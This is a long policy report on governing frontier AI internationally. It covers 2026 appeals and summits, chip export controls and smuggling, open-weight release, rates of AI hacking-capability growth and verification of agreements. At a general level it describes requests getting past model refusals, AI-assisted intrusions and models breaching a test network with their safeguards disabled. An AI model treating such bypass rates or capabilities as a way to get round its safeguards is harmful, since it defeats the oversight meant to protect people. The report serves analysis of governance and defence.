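### Three appeals in one autumn

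That appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
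- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

On 21 September, the launch day, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch. The United States was then proposing to China a separate arrangement for notifying each other of AI incidents, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

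Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency has inspectors and legal agreements with states that give them access. The call creates neither, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that it also leaves the capability thresholds undefined. The call asks companies for "mandatory" testing, but a legislature would have to require it, and the signatories did not promise to introduce such laws at home.

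The Paris Call of 9 November asks more of the people who signed it. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's copy set out three commitments:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- Everyone involved is responsible according to their role. Developers will follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and will be able to shut their models down, even during training and internal use.
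- Signatories will share information about serious incidents and work on early warnings. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The promise about shutdowns covers developers' own tests, where the summer's incidents began and which the AI Act may not fully cover. It applies only to operations within a developer's control, so it cannot cover copies of an open-weight model. The signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing such a model's safeguards but propose no remedy. A promise to follow national standards also adds nothing in countries without such standards.

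The reported number of signatories rose during November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed nine states and nine companies that signed on 9 November. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, spoke of 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November, and Macron said on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Five of the first nine states had also backed the Norwegian-Finnish call at its launch, but France and Britain had not. The Dutch list did not include the United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company.

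Macron wants agreement with the Paris principles to be a condition for market access. If a large market adopted that idea, a company that refused to sign would lose access to it, though signing would still be easier than complying. The signatories also recognise a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, but the Paris text would not give the bank a legal claim.

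The Bridgetown summit, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November, was not meant to negotiate rules. It ended with a call for more investment in developing countries' AI capacity and a request from Guterres for a framework on AI risk. He asked states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), though UN News quoted him more cautiously, as calling on them to "begin discussions". He had already asked for such a framework in his General Assembly speech in September, so Bridgetown mostly added a deadline and a list of contents, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models.

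"It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said of the framework. He told Goldberg that countries would make different choices but share terminology, comparable evaluations and lessons from serious incidents. Independent oversight is hard to reconcile with a voluntary framework, because an overseer needs access to models, and companies and their governments can refuse it. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and his successor will have to promote the idea at the May Dialogue, a Swiss AI summit in June and a G20 summit in Manchester in December 2027. Guterres intends to recommend it to his successor, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

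### What can change a developer's conduct today

Of these instruments, only the AI Act can currently force a developer to act against its wishes. It has already made companies, including developers based outside Europe, answer questions under threat of a fine. Whether the Act will change how they build and test models depends on the first investigations, none of which had been announced by early December.

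The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call can influence a company that cares about its reputation or expects its promises to become law. They also give employees and journalists a written standard to hold the company to. The Council of Europe convention works slowly because it depends on national legislation. The Hiroshima reports, the International Network, the UN Panel and the Dialogue provide information and discussion. The Norwegian-Finnish call and the Bridgetown framework are still proposals.

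Information can be useful even when it doesn't force anyone to act. A health ministry that cannot test a chatbot itself could reject it based on another country's published results, and an alert about one break-in could help the next target prepare. Both depend on developers knowing what their systems have done and being willing to tell others.

The AI Act does not cover military uses, and it has little power over developers that sell nothing in Europe. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to developers, so the police must deal with a fraudster who runs a downloaded model at home.

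## Where can oversight stop misuse, and when does it need other countries?

A fine on a developer acts at one point in the chain of events that leads to misuse. Suppose a criminal gang wants an AI model to help it break into a hospital's computers. Some company must have obtained enough chips to train the model, then tested and released it. The gang has to open an account or steal the model's files, and then get useful help from the model. The hospital's software must have a flaw that nobody has fixed. Afterwards the police may or may not find the gang. A government could intervene at each of these points, but some are largely outside its control.

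### Chips and export licences

Chips are the earliest point at which governments can act. Training a frontier model takes a data centre full of them, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers it unlikely that this work will ever be done across many home computers. Export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before shipping certain goods abroad, therefore give a government some say over who can build such a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them one of the few tools that can stop a buyer from amassing dangerous amounts of computing power.

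The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the limits to chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, had engineered to fall just below them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed part of this policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for chips of the H200 class, which are powerful but not Nvidia's best, and officials now decide case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do, and the buyer must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

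There is fairly good evidence that China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that this share had fallen over time. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that has argued for strict controls, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's best-known chip designer, will produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. American rules do not explain the whole gap, because China itself has restricted imports of some Nvidia chips.

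Smugglers have evaded export controls on a large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the end of 2025 they had probably brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, about a third of China's total. The paper estimates about 530,000 based on chips that went missing outside China and about 700,000 based on sellers inside it. The overall range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Trade records also point to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

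Licensing decisions may come to matter more than smuggling. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters. That is about twice the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in the previous two years, though an approved chip may never ship.

Until November 2026, Chinese firms could also rent computing power in countries such as Singapore, whose data centres could buy chips without a licence. A US rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this gap. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. If a data centre does not explain how it checks its customers, the law presumes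 that the exporter knew. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries that already required licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

These figures show who has computing power, but nobody has established how many attacks the controls have prevented, if any. The spies who used Claude in 2025 worked through Anthropic's service, so they needed no restricted chips. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose report came out of China's World Internet Conference, say that controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. Chip controls probably hinder a government that wants to run models on a vast scale, for surveillance or its army, more than they hinder a gang that rents what it needs.

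The United States can impose these controls alone because its companies design the leading chips, but it cannot enforce them alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country and block equivalent access through the cloud. The controls provided no way to do any of this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that the United States could not enforce its existing policies without some kind of customer checks. The November rule partly deals with the cloud, but its checks depend on what foreign data centres report about their own customers. Selling restricted chips is also legal inside China, so American prosecutors can do little about dealers there. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but it has opposed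 a bill that would make such checks compulsory.

### Testing and guarding a model

Tests can reveal a trained model's dangerous abilities before the public gets access to it. After testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI withheld some of the model's cyber capabilities from ordinary customers. Tests prevent misuse only if someone acts on the results, and in this case OpenAI made that decision itself. The EU can require tests of models sold in Europe, and any country where a developer is based could also require tests, but neither can control a release elsewhere.

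*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The paper found no common standard for such decisions and no way for outsiders to verify whether companies followed their own safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. Meta, for instance, had released its most advanced models at the time without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

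There is little evidence about how well developers protect their models' files from theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case, which could mean that security is good, that few capable thieves have tried, or that victims have not noticed.

A government can set security rules for developers on its territory and forbid them to send model weights abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how American export law moved from chips to the models themselves. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The Trump administration never enforced this rule, and a November 2026 rule formally removed the control, according to Holland & Knight. A licence requirement can stop a company from selling weights to the wrong customer, but it doesn't prevent theft.

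### Accounts, refusals and warnings

For most criminals, opening an account is easier than stealing a model. The developer's customer checks, refusals and monitoring work best together. In OpenAI's test, about one forbidden request in twelve got past GPT-6 Astra's own refusals. If each request had the same independent chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, unless OpenAI's filters stopped them. Monitoring lets the company notice the failed attempts and close the account before one succeeds. Still, Anthropic caught the spies who were using Claude only after they had broken into a handful of organisations.

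The developer controls every copy of a hosted model, so the law of the developer's home country can affect users anywhere. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a US government letter required a licence before any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person, wherever that person was. This appears to be the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone in June. That immediately ended access for people using the models for defence, as well as for any attackers.

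A banned user can try another company. If companies warned each other about the accounts they closed, the user would run out of alternatives sooner. There is little public evidence on how well this works. A country could organise such warnings among its own companies, but the user could still turn to a developer abroad that received none. The Paris Call commits signatories to share information about serious incidents, and a closed account may not count as one. Wider sharing could also cause an innocent person banned by one company to lose access everywhere.

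### Defences that do not depend on the model

Some defences work whichever model the attacker uses, even a downloaded model that its developer can no longer control. Someone who wants to make a virus may need DNA as well as advice. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the buyer's identity. Researchers can test this screening by placing disguised orders and counting how many suppliers fill them, though a good result would not show whether a determined criminal could get past it. A country can require its suppliers to screen orders and its laboratories to buy only from suppliers that do. But it cannot stop a buyer abroad from using a careless foreign supplier, and a virus released there could still spread to other countries.

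Fixing software protects the hospital even if every AI safeguard has failed. Mozilla's surge of Firefox fixes in April 2026 shows that defenders can work much faster with AI, but it doesn't show how many attacks the fixes prevented. A company or government can do much of this work without anyone else's agreement, and a fix can protect users worldwide once they install it.

Policing comes last, and it can punish past attacks and deter future ones. It often needs help from the country where the suspect lives. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that the EU's cybersecurity agency classed 322 of the 11,079 attacks it recorded in a year as affecting more than one member state. That figure probably understates how often police need foreign help, because an attack on a single country can also come from abroad. Chip smuggling shows how much national police can do. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged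 three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, in a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors allege in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers reached China, and other passages suggest they believe at least half of the chips did.

### Best effort, sum of efforts and weakest link

The economist Scott Barrett's work on global public goods helps explain why these controls differ in how much they depend on other countries. A global public good benefits every country, including those that did nothing to provide it, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) classifies these goods by whose effort determines the result.

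Some public goods depend on the single best effort. If one country built a system to deflect an asteroid, everyone would be safe. Others depend on total effort, as with climate change, where cutting a tonne of emissions helps equally wherever it happens. A weakest-link good depends on whoever does least. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* gives the example of an island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines how well the wall protects everyone. Eradicating a disease works the same way, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it.

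| Control | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Sum of efforts | Each smuggled chip adds a little computing power, so a partial block still helps |
| Testing a model | Best effort | One capable institute can publish results that everyone uses |
| Deciding whether to release a model | Weakest link | One careless release can make a capability available everywhere |
| Protecting a model's files | Weakest link | A thief needs only one copy |
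| Customer checks, refusals and monitoring | Weakest link | A persistent user can move to the most careless service |
| Sharing warnings about banned users | Sum of efforts | Each company that joins closes off one more alternative |
| Screening DNA orders | Weakest link | A buyer needs only one careless supplier |
| Fixing software | Best effort to write the fix, sum of efforts to install it | One good fix serves everyone, but each user must install it |
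| Policing | Sum of efforts | Each arrest removes some offenders, though those in a safe haven remain |

Chips and model files belong in different categories because a thief can make any number of copies of a file but not of a chip. Controls on chips can therefore be useful even if some chips are smuggled, but a single leak of a model's files could undo years of good security at every other developer.

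Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) applies the idea to deliberate harm, calling defence against bioterrorism a weakest-link good. Each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own prevention and cannot rely on others to stop an attack. Barrett therefore expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, such as by stockpiling vaccines.

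He also doubts that a treaty is the right tool for weakest-link goods, because they need everyone to take part and states are free to stay out of a treaty. The smallpox campaign succeeded through coordination and money. International assistance came to about $98 million, and the world gained an estimated $1.35 billion a year from eradication. Some poor countries could not have eliminated smallpox alone, so paying for their campaigns also served the donors. A rich country could similarly pay for DNA screening or computer security in a poorer one. It would be harder to buy the cooperation of a developer that attracts customers by being lax.

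### An illustration with six developers

As an invented example, suppose six developers have equally capable models, and each has a 90% chance that its safeguards will hold for a year. If the chances are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Common standards that raised each developer's chance to 98% would raise the combined chance to 89%. But if the sixth developer didn't adopt the standards and had only a 50% chance, the combined chance would be 45%.

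The standards still helped in that last case, since the joint figure would have been 30% if the other five had stayed at 90%. But the five can do very little more, because even perfect safeguards at all of them would leave the figure at 50%. Bringing the outsider up to 90% would raise the joint figure to 81%. Once the other developers are fairly careful, it is better to persuade or pay the outsider to improve its safeguards than to tighten the rules for everyone else.

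The calculation assumes that developers' failures are independent. In practice, a trick that gets past one model may work on several, and developers may buy the same filtering software. If six developers each avoided failure in 90% of years and always failed together, 90% of years would have no failures, but in the rest every model would be exposed at once. If their failures never coincided, at least one developer would fail in 60% of years. The share of years without a failure could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Common standards might also make failures coincide more often if everyone met them in the same way.

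The result with a lax outsider hardly depends on this assumption. If five developers' safeguards each have a 98% chance of holding and the sixth's have a 50% chance, the chance that all six hold must lie between 40% and 50%, however the failures are related. The calculation is crude in other ways. It treats every failure as equally serious, whereas a determined attacker would look for the weakest service and a careless one might give up after the first refusal. A failed safeguard also does not necessarily lead to a successful attack, because the hospital may have fixed its software. And a lax developer with a much less capable model should not count as one of the six.

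### Is national law enough?

Only developers with highly capable models matter here, which is a good argument for relying on national law. If only a handful of companies could supply the dangerous capability, a treaty among 193 countries is unnecessary. The United States and China together produced nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, so their governments could regulate most of the relevant companies directly.

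Countries with large markets can also regulate foreign companies. The EU can fine an American developer, and American chip rules apply to data centres around the world. Governments can do this quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security released its November rule three days before it took effect, whereas a treaty can take years to negotiate. Governments acting alone can also correct mistakes without asking other countries, and those that want strict rules do not have to weaken them to satisfy the rest. Software fixes and domestic DNA screening add protection without foreign consent. On this view, international agreements would take a lot of effort and add fairly little.

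This argument is strong for models hosted by domestic developers, but much weaker for theft. A government can order its companies to protect their model files, but it cannot make a foreign developer with an equally capable model do so. Spies who stole that developer's files could use the model against hospitals anywhere. A developer that sells nothing in Europe or the United States also has little to fear from their fines. Washington could restrict such a developer's access to chips, but smuggling weakens those restrictions, and a company that has already trained its model can still release it.

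National rules can also change faster than other countries can adapt. The United States announced worldwide chip licensing in January 2025, abandoned it in May, eased sales of H200 chips to China in January 2026 and tightened the rules on rented computing power in November. These changes may each have served American interests, but a country that relied on American law for its protection could not have planned for them. An agreement could require states to give notice before leaving, but it would not remove the problem because they could still leave.

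Countries don't need identical laws to fill these gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that coordination has to deal with the gaps that cross-border development and use create, and can do so through shared evaluation, incident reporting and information exchange. Some international work may still be unavoidable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that even checking whether states keep an agreement will probably require cooperation, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. In the hospital's case, the government most needs help from the country where the gang lives and from the countries whose developers have comparable models.

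Help from other countries in stopping an attack depends on their governments wanting it to stop. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, warns against stretching the idea of a public good to outcomes that not everyone regards as beneficial. Most governments want fewer criminal attacks on hospitals, but a government that employs hackers to spy on its rivals does not want better monitoring of those hackers. The rivals would have to rely mainly on their own defences.

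## How long can restrictions hold while AI capabilities grow and spread?

Restricting a dangerous capability protects a hospital from a gang only until the gang can get the same capability elsewhere. In late 2026 that may take less than a year, because the best models improve quickly and models that anyone can download follow a few months behind. Governments usually need much longer to agree on rules. The best measurements of how fast the top models improve and how fast downloadable models follow concern computer attacks, and progress in biology or persuasion may be faster or slower.

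### How fast capabilities grow

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures progress in hacking by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete. It records or estimates this time for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

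Leaving out any single model changes the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI relied on estimated times for most tasks. Other researchers have reached similar figures. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 tasks and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests models on general software tasks, imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

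Two models that AISI tested in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, partly because they succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks. When AISI removed its limit on how much text a model may process on each task, success rates rose so high that it could no longer calculate a length.

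The newest result, from 1 December 2026, comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building without planting a way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The result is pass or fail on one network and doesn't give a new doubling time.

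Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models might have done better with larger budgets or a human helper. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

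### How fast they spread

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu released in June, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models of February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it was comparable to a model from November 2025.

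The gap may no longer be shrinking. The research group Epoch AI has its own index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses it to place GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months.

The lag also depends on the test. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. It completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first success by a closed model. But on 41 tests of building attacks on known software flaws, it never reached the most serious outcome, which leading models reached 20 times on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*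 (2026). An open model may match an older closed model's best single result long before it is as reliable.

Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open model.

Haigh expects open models with hacking skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's in 2027. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put its open equivalent between January and April 2027. However, AISI warns that past lags do not show whether open developers can repeat the unusually large advances of April 2026.

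### Why an open release is final

Because anyone can copy published weights, a developer cannot take them back or monitor their use. Özcan and colleagues add that users who adapt a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safety training, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Licence terms are a poor substitute for control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes.

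Developers have several options between keeping a model entirely to themselves and giving it to everyone.

| Way of releasing a model | Who can use it | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, for all customers | Anyone with an account | Monitor use, repair faults, close accounts, withdraw the model | A banned user can try another name or another company |
| Hosted, for selected customers | Checked users, such as security teams | The same, with fewer accounts to watch | The developer decides who benefits |
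| Weights shared with selected partners | Organisations under contract | Enforce the contract | One leak can make the model public |
| Weights published after a delay | Selected users first, then everyone | Keep full control until publication | The delay helps only if defenders use it |
| Weights published at once | Everyone | Offer a better version, or sue over the licence | Nobody can recall the copies |

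Özcan and colleagues want developers to choose among such tiers based on a rigorous risk assessment, and to make a model more open only when credible evidence shows that its risks are manageable. For the many models that pose little danger, this would keep most of the benefits of open release, including cheap access for poorer countries.

But a tiered system restrains only the developers that follow it, so one careless release can defeat it. National rules had barely addressed this problem when Özcan and colleagues surveyed them in mid-2025. The EU's code of practice acknowledged that developers cannot easily monitor open models after release, so it emphasised safeguards before release. China's 2023 rules covered both open and closed models but dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The United States had no enforceable framework for open weights.

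### How long institutions take

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules for general-purpose models from August 2026, 64 months later. Lawmakers added these rules during negotiations, after chatbots had become popular. The last 24 months of the delay came after the Act had entered into force, because lawmakers gave companies and regulators time to prepare. A future law could shorten that period.

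The framework that Guterres requested in November 2026 is meant to take far less time. If governments complete it in 12 months, the length of tasks that AI models can handle would grow about 5.9 times in that period if it doubles every 4.7 months. It would grow about 4.3 times at Lyptus's rate of 5.7 months, and about 2.8 times at AISI's older estimate of 8 months. A model that can handle tasks six times as long is not necessarily six times as dangerous, and the trend could slow down or speed up within the year.

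If open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, they would match the best models of November 2026 between March and June 2027, before the framework was ready. When governments completed it in November 2027, the best downloadable models would match the best closed models from between April and July of that year.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes for a global agreement on AI and has promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). G20 leaders do not meet until December 2027. If Haigh is right about open models, an agreement at that meeting would probably come too late to stop Astra's hacking skills from spreading, though it could still affect later models.

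Officials who already have legal powers can act much faster, as the American export rule of November 2026 shows. An international agreement could do the same by settling in advance who may act and on what evidence, so that governments do not have to renegotiate for each new model.

### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may lose the option of restricting advanced AI before they decide that they want it. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that favours halting the development of more powerful AI. His argument has four steps:

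1. Governments may one day conclude that further development is too dangerous.
2. At present they could stop it, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips.
3. Various developments could take this ability away, and many of them are hard to reverse.
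4. Nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should take inexpensive precautions now.

The claim that governments could act now is fairly strong for training, but smuggling already weakens it. By Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 several times the computing power that Barnett says a frontier model may need. These chips probably have many owners, which would make them hard to use together. But researchers are working on ways to train one model across many small sites, and scattered chips will matter more if these methods succeed.

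Controlling training also does not affect models that already exist. Barnett notes that a few chips can run a model once it is trained. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a developer promised to delete a dangerous model, other governments could not verify that no copy remained. This is the best-supported part of his argument.

Improvements in training methods are harder to predict. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in about 20 months at the fastest. These estimates are therefore compatible with restrictions holding for most of a decade or for less than two years. Progress could also stall before training needed so few chips.

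Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose control. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse, and four reversible. The reversible ones include states' refusal to accept inspections and the political influence of AI companies, which people often treat as the main obstacles. A government can later agree to inspections, but it cannot undo the spread of a better training method once researchers everywhere know it.

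The spread of chips may be less permanent than Barnett suggests. Chips become outdated, and a smuggled stock loses value if its owners cannot replace it. But better training methods would let old chips do more.

The final step depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett includes models that could do catastrophic harm, help build a model that could, or be modified to do either. With no reliable test for any of these, a cautious government might restrict many harmless models. Without a visible threshold, it is also impossible to show that the window will close soon. His proposed precautions, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities, would be useful even if the window never closes. Limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers is more questionable, because it would make universities and small firms depend on large cloud companies.

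Barnett is concerned with catastrophe, but much of the misuse seen so far doesn't require AI powerful enough to cause one. It is already too late to stop people from using open models to make sexual deepfakes. In July, the UN Scientific Panel warned that the window for effective global rules was open but might not stay open for long, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency. The panel also found that the more than 40 existing governance frameworks were fragmented and that hardly anyone had tested whether they work.

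### Rules that follow capabilities

One way to keep rules from going out of date is to attach them to what a model can do. For example, a law could require strict security and outside review once a model can break into a well-defended network without help. Unlike a limit on computing power, such a law would not need amending when training methods changed. OpenAI uses this approach internally with its "critical" category.

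Such rules depend on tests, and tests tend to understate what models can do. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex process five times as much text, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. AISI also found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the earlier version had failed to complete, so a single test before release is not enough. Barnett adds that benchmark scores are hard to convert into a level of risk, which makes it difficult to set a legal threshold. Tests can also quickly become useless, as happened with Zero Energy.

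A regulator would also need a safety margin. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months and officials need a year to respond, they must set the trigger at about one sixth of the level they consider dangerous. With three months to respond, they could set it at about two thirds. A very low trigger would affect many ordinary models, so faster procedures would reduce the burden on developers as well as the danger. A trigger that depends on testing a finished model comes too late to prevent its creation, so developers would have to test during training, while they still control the weights.

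Another approach is to put general duties in an agreement and leave the technical details to a body that can revise them, which would avoid a new treaty for every new kind of model. Trager's proposed standards organisation could work like this. The body would have to revise the details often. If it limited training compute, for example, it would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year to keep covering models of the same capability, even at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites.

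Faster updates would involve less consent from governments. Those that accept the original agreement may object when experts tighten it, and could refuse to copy the new version into their laws. The experts would also need information held by developers, which would give companies considerable influence over the result.

### Using the delay to strengthen defences

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time to prepare. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. They write that similarly capable models had arrived within five months, citing GLM-5.3 as their example. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3. Barry's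 estimate of the lag suggests that GLM-5.3 was closer to the models that came just before Mythos Preview. By either estimate, defenders have only months.

Software makers must also fix the weaknesses they find, and publishing a fix can help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before the updated browser reaches its users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments at Epoch AI showing that GLM-5.3 could use that interval to attack several recent versions of the browser. Software makers can shorten the interval, but a hospital with old equipment may have no update to install. The NCSC advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot repair.

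*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites more optimistic experts, who believe that familiar security measures and policy choices can largely control the risks. The NCSC's advice partly supports this view, since it consists mostly of standard precautions such as stronger logins, backups and fewer systems exposed to the internet. But many organisations have neglected these precautions for years and now have less time to catch up.

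### Slowing development itself

If institutions cannot move faster, governments and companies could try to slow the technology. Amodei argued for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If the doubling time rose from 4.7 to 9.4 months, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.4, instead of 5.9, during the year that Guterres allowed for his framework. Growth would still be rapid, but regulators and defenders would face models much closer to those they had already tested.

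Barnett accepts that a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification. A pause by the leading companies alone could also use up the time that defenders rely on. If those companies stopped for six months while open developers continued at their present pace, a lag of 4 to 7 months would nearly disappear. ChinaTalk's argument suggests instead that if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models, slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. The steady lag between open and closed models is consistent with that, but it would look much the same if both groups were progressing independently.

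A slowdown also delays models that could help defenders, whose gains so far have come largely from advanced AI. Giving security teams a new model before its public release would avoid some of that delay. But the most capable systems would still be running inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack began.

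## Can governments check that others keep an AI agreement?

If rival countries agreed to slow AI development together, each would want to know that the others had really slowed down. Verification covers the ways in which one party to an agreement can check that another is keeping it. How hard that is depends on what the agreement requires. Suppose the United States and China agreed on three rules:

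- Nobody in either country may train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. To check this, inspectors must know where the large groups of chips are and what those chips have computed.
- Developers must test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Inspectors need an honest test result and proof that the developer released the same model it tested.
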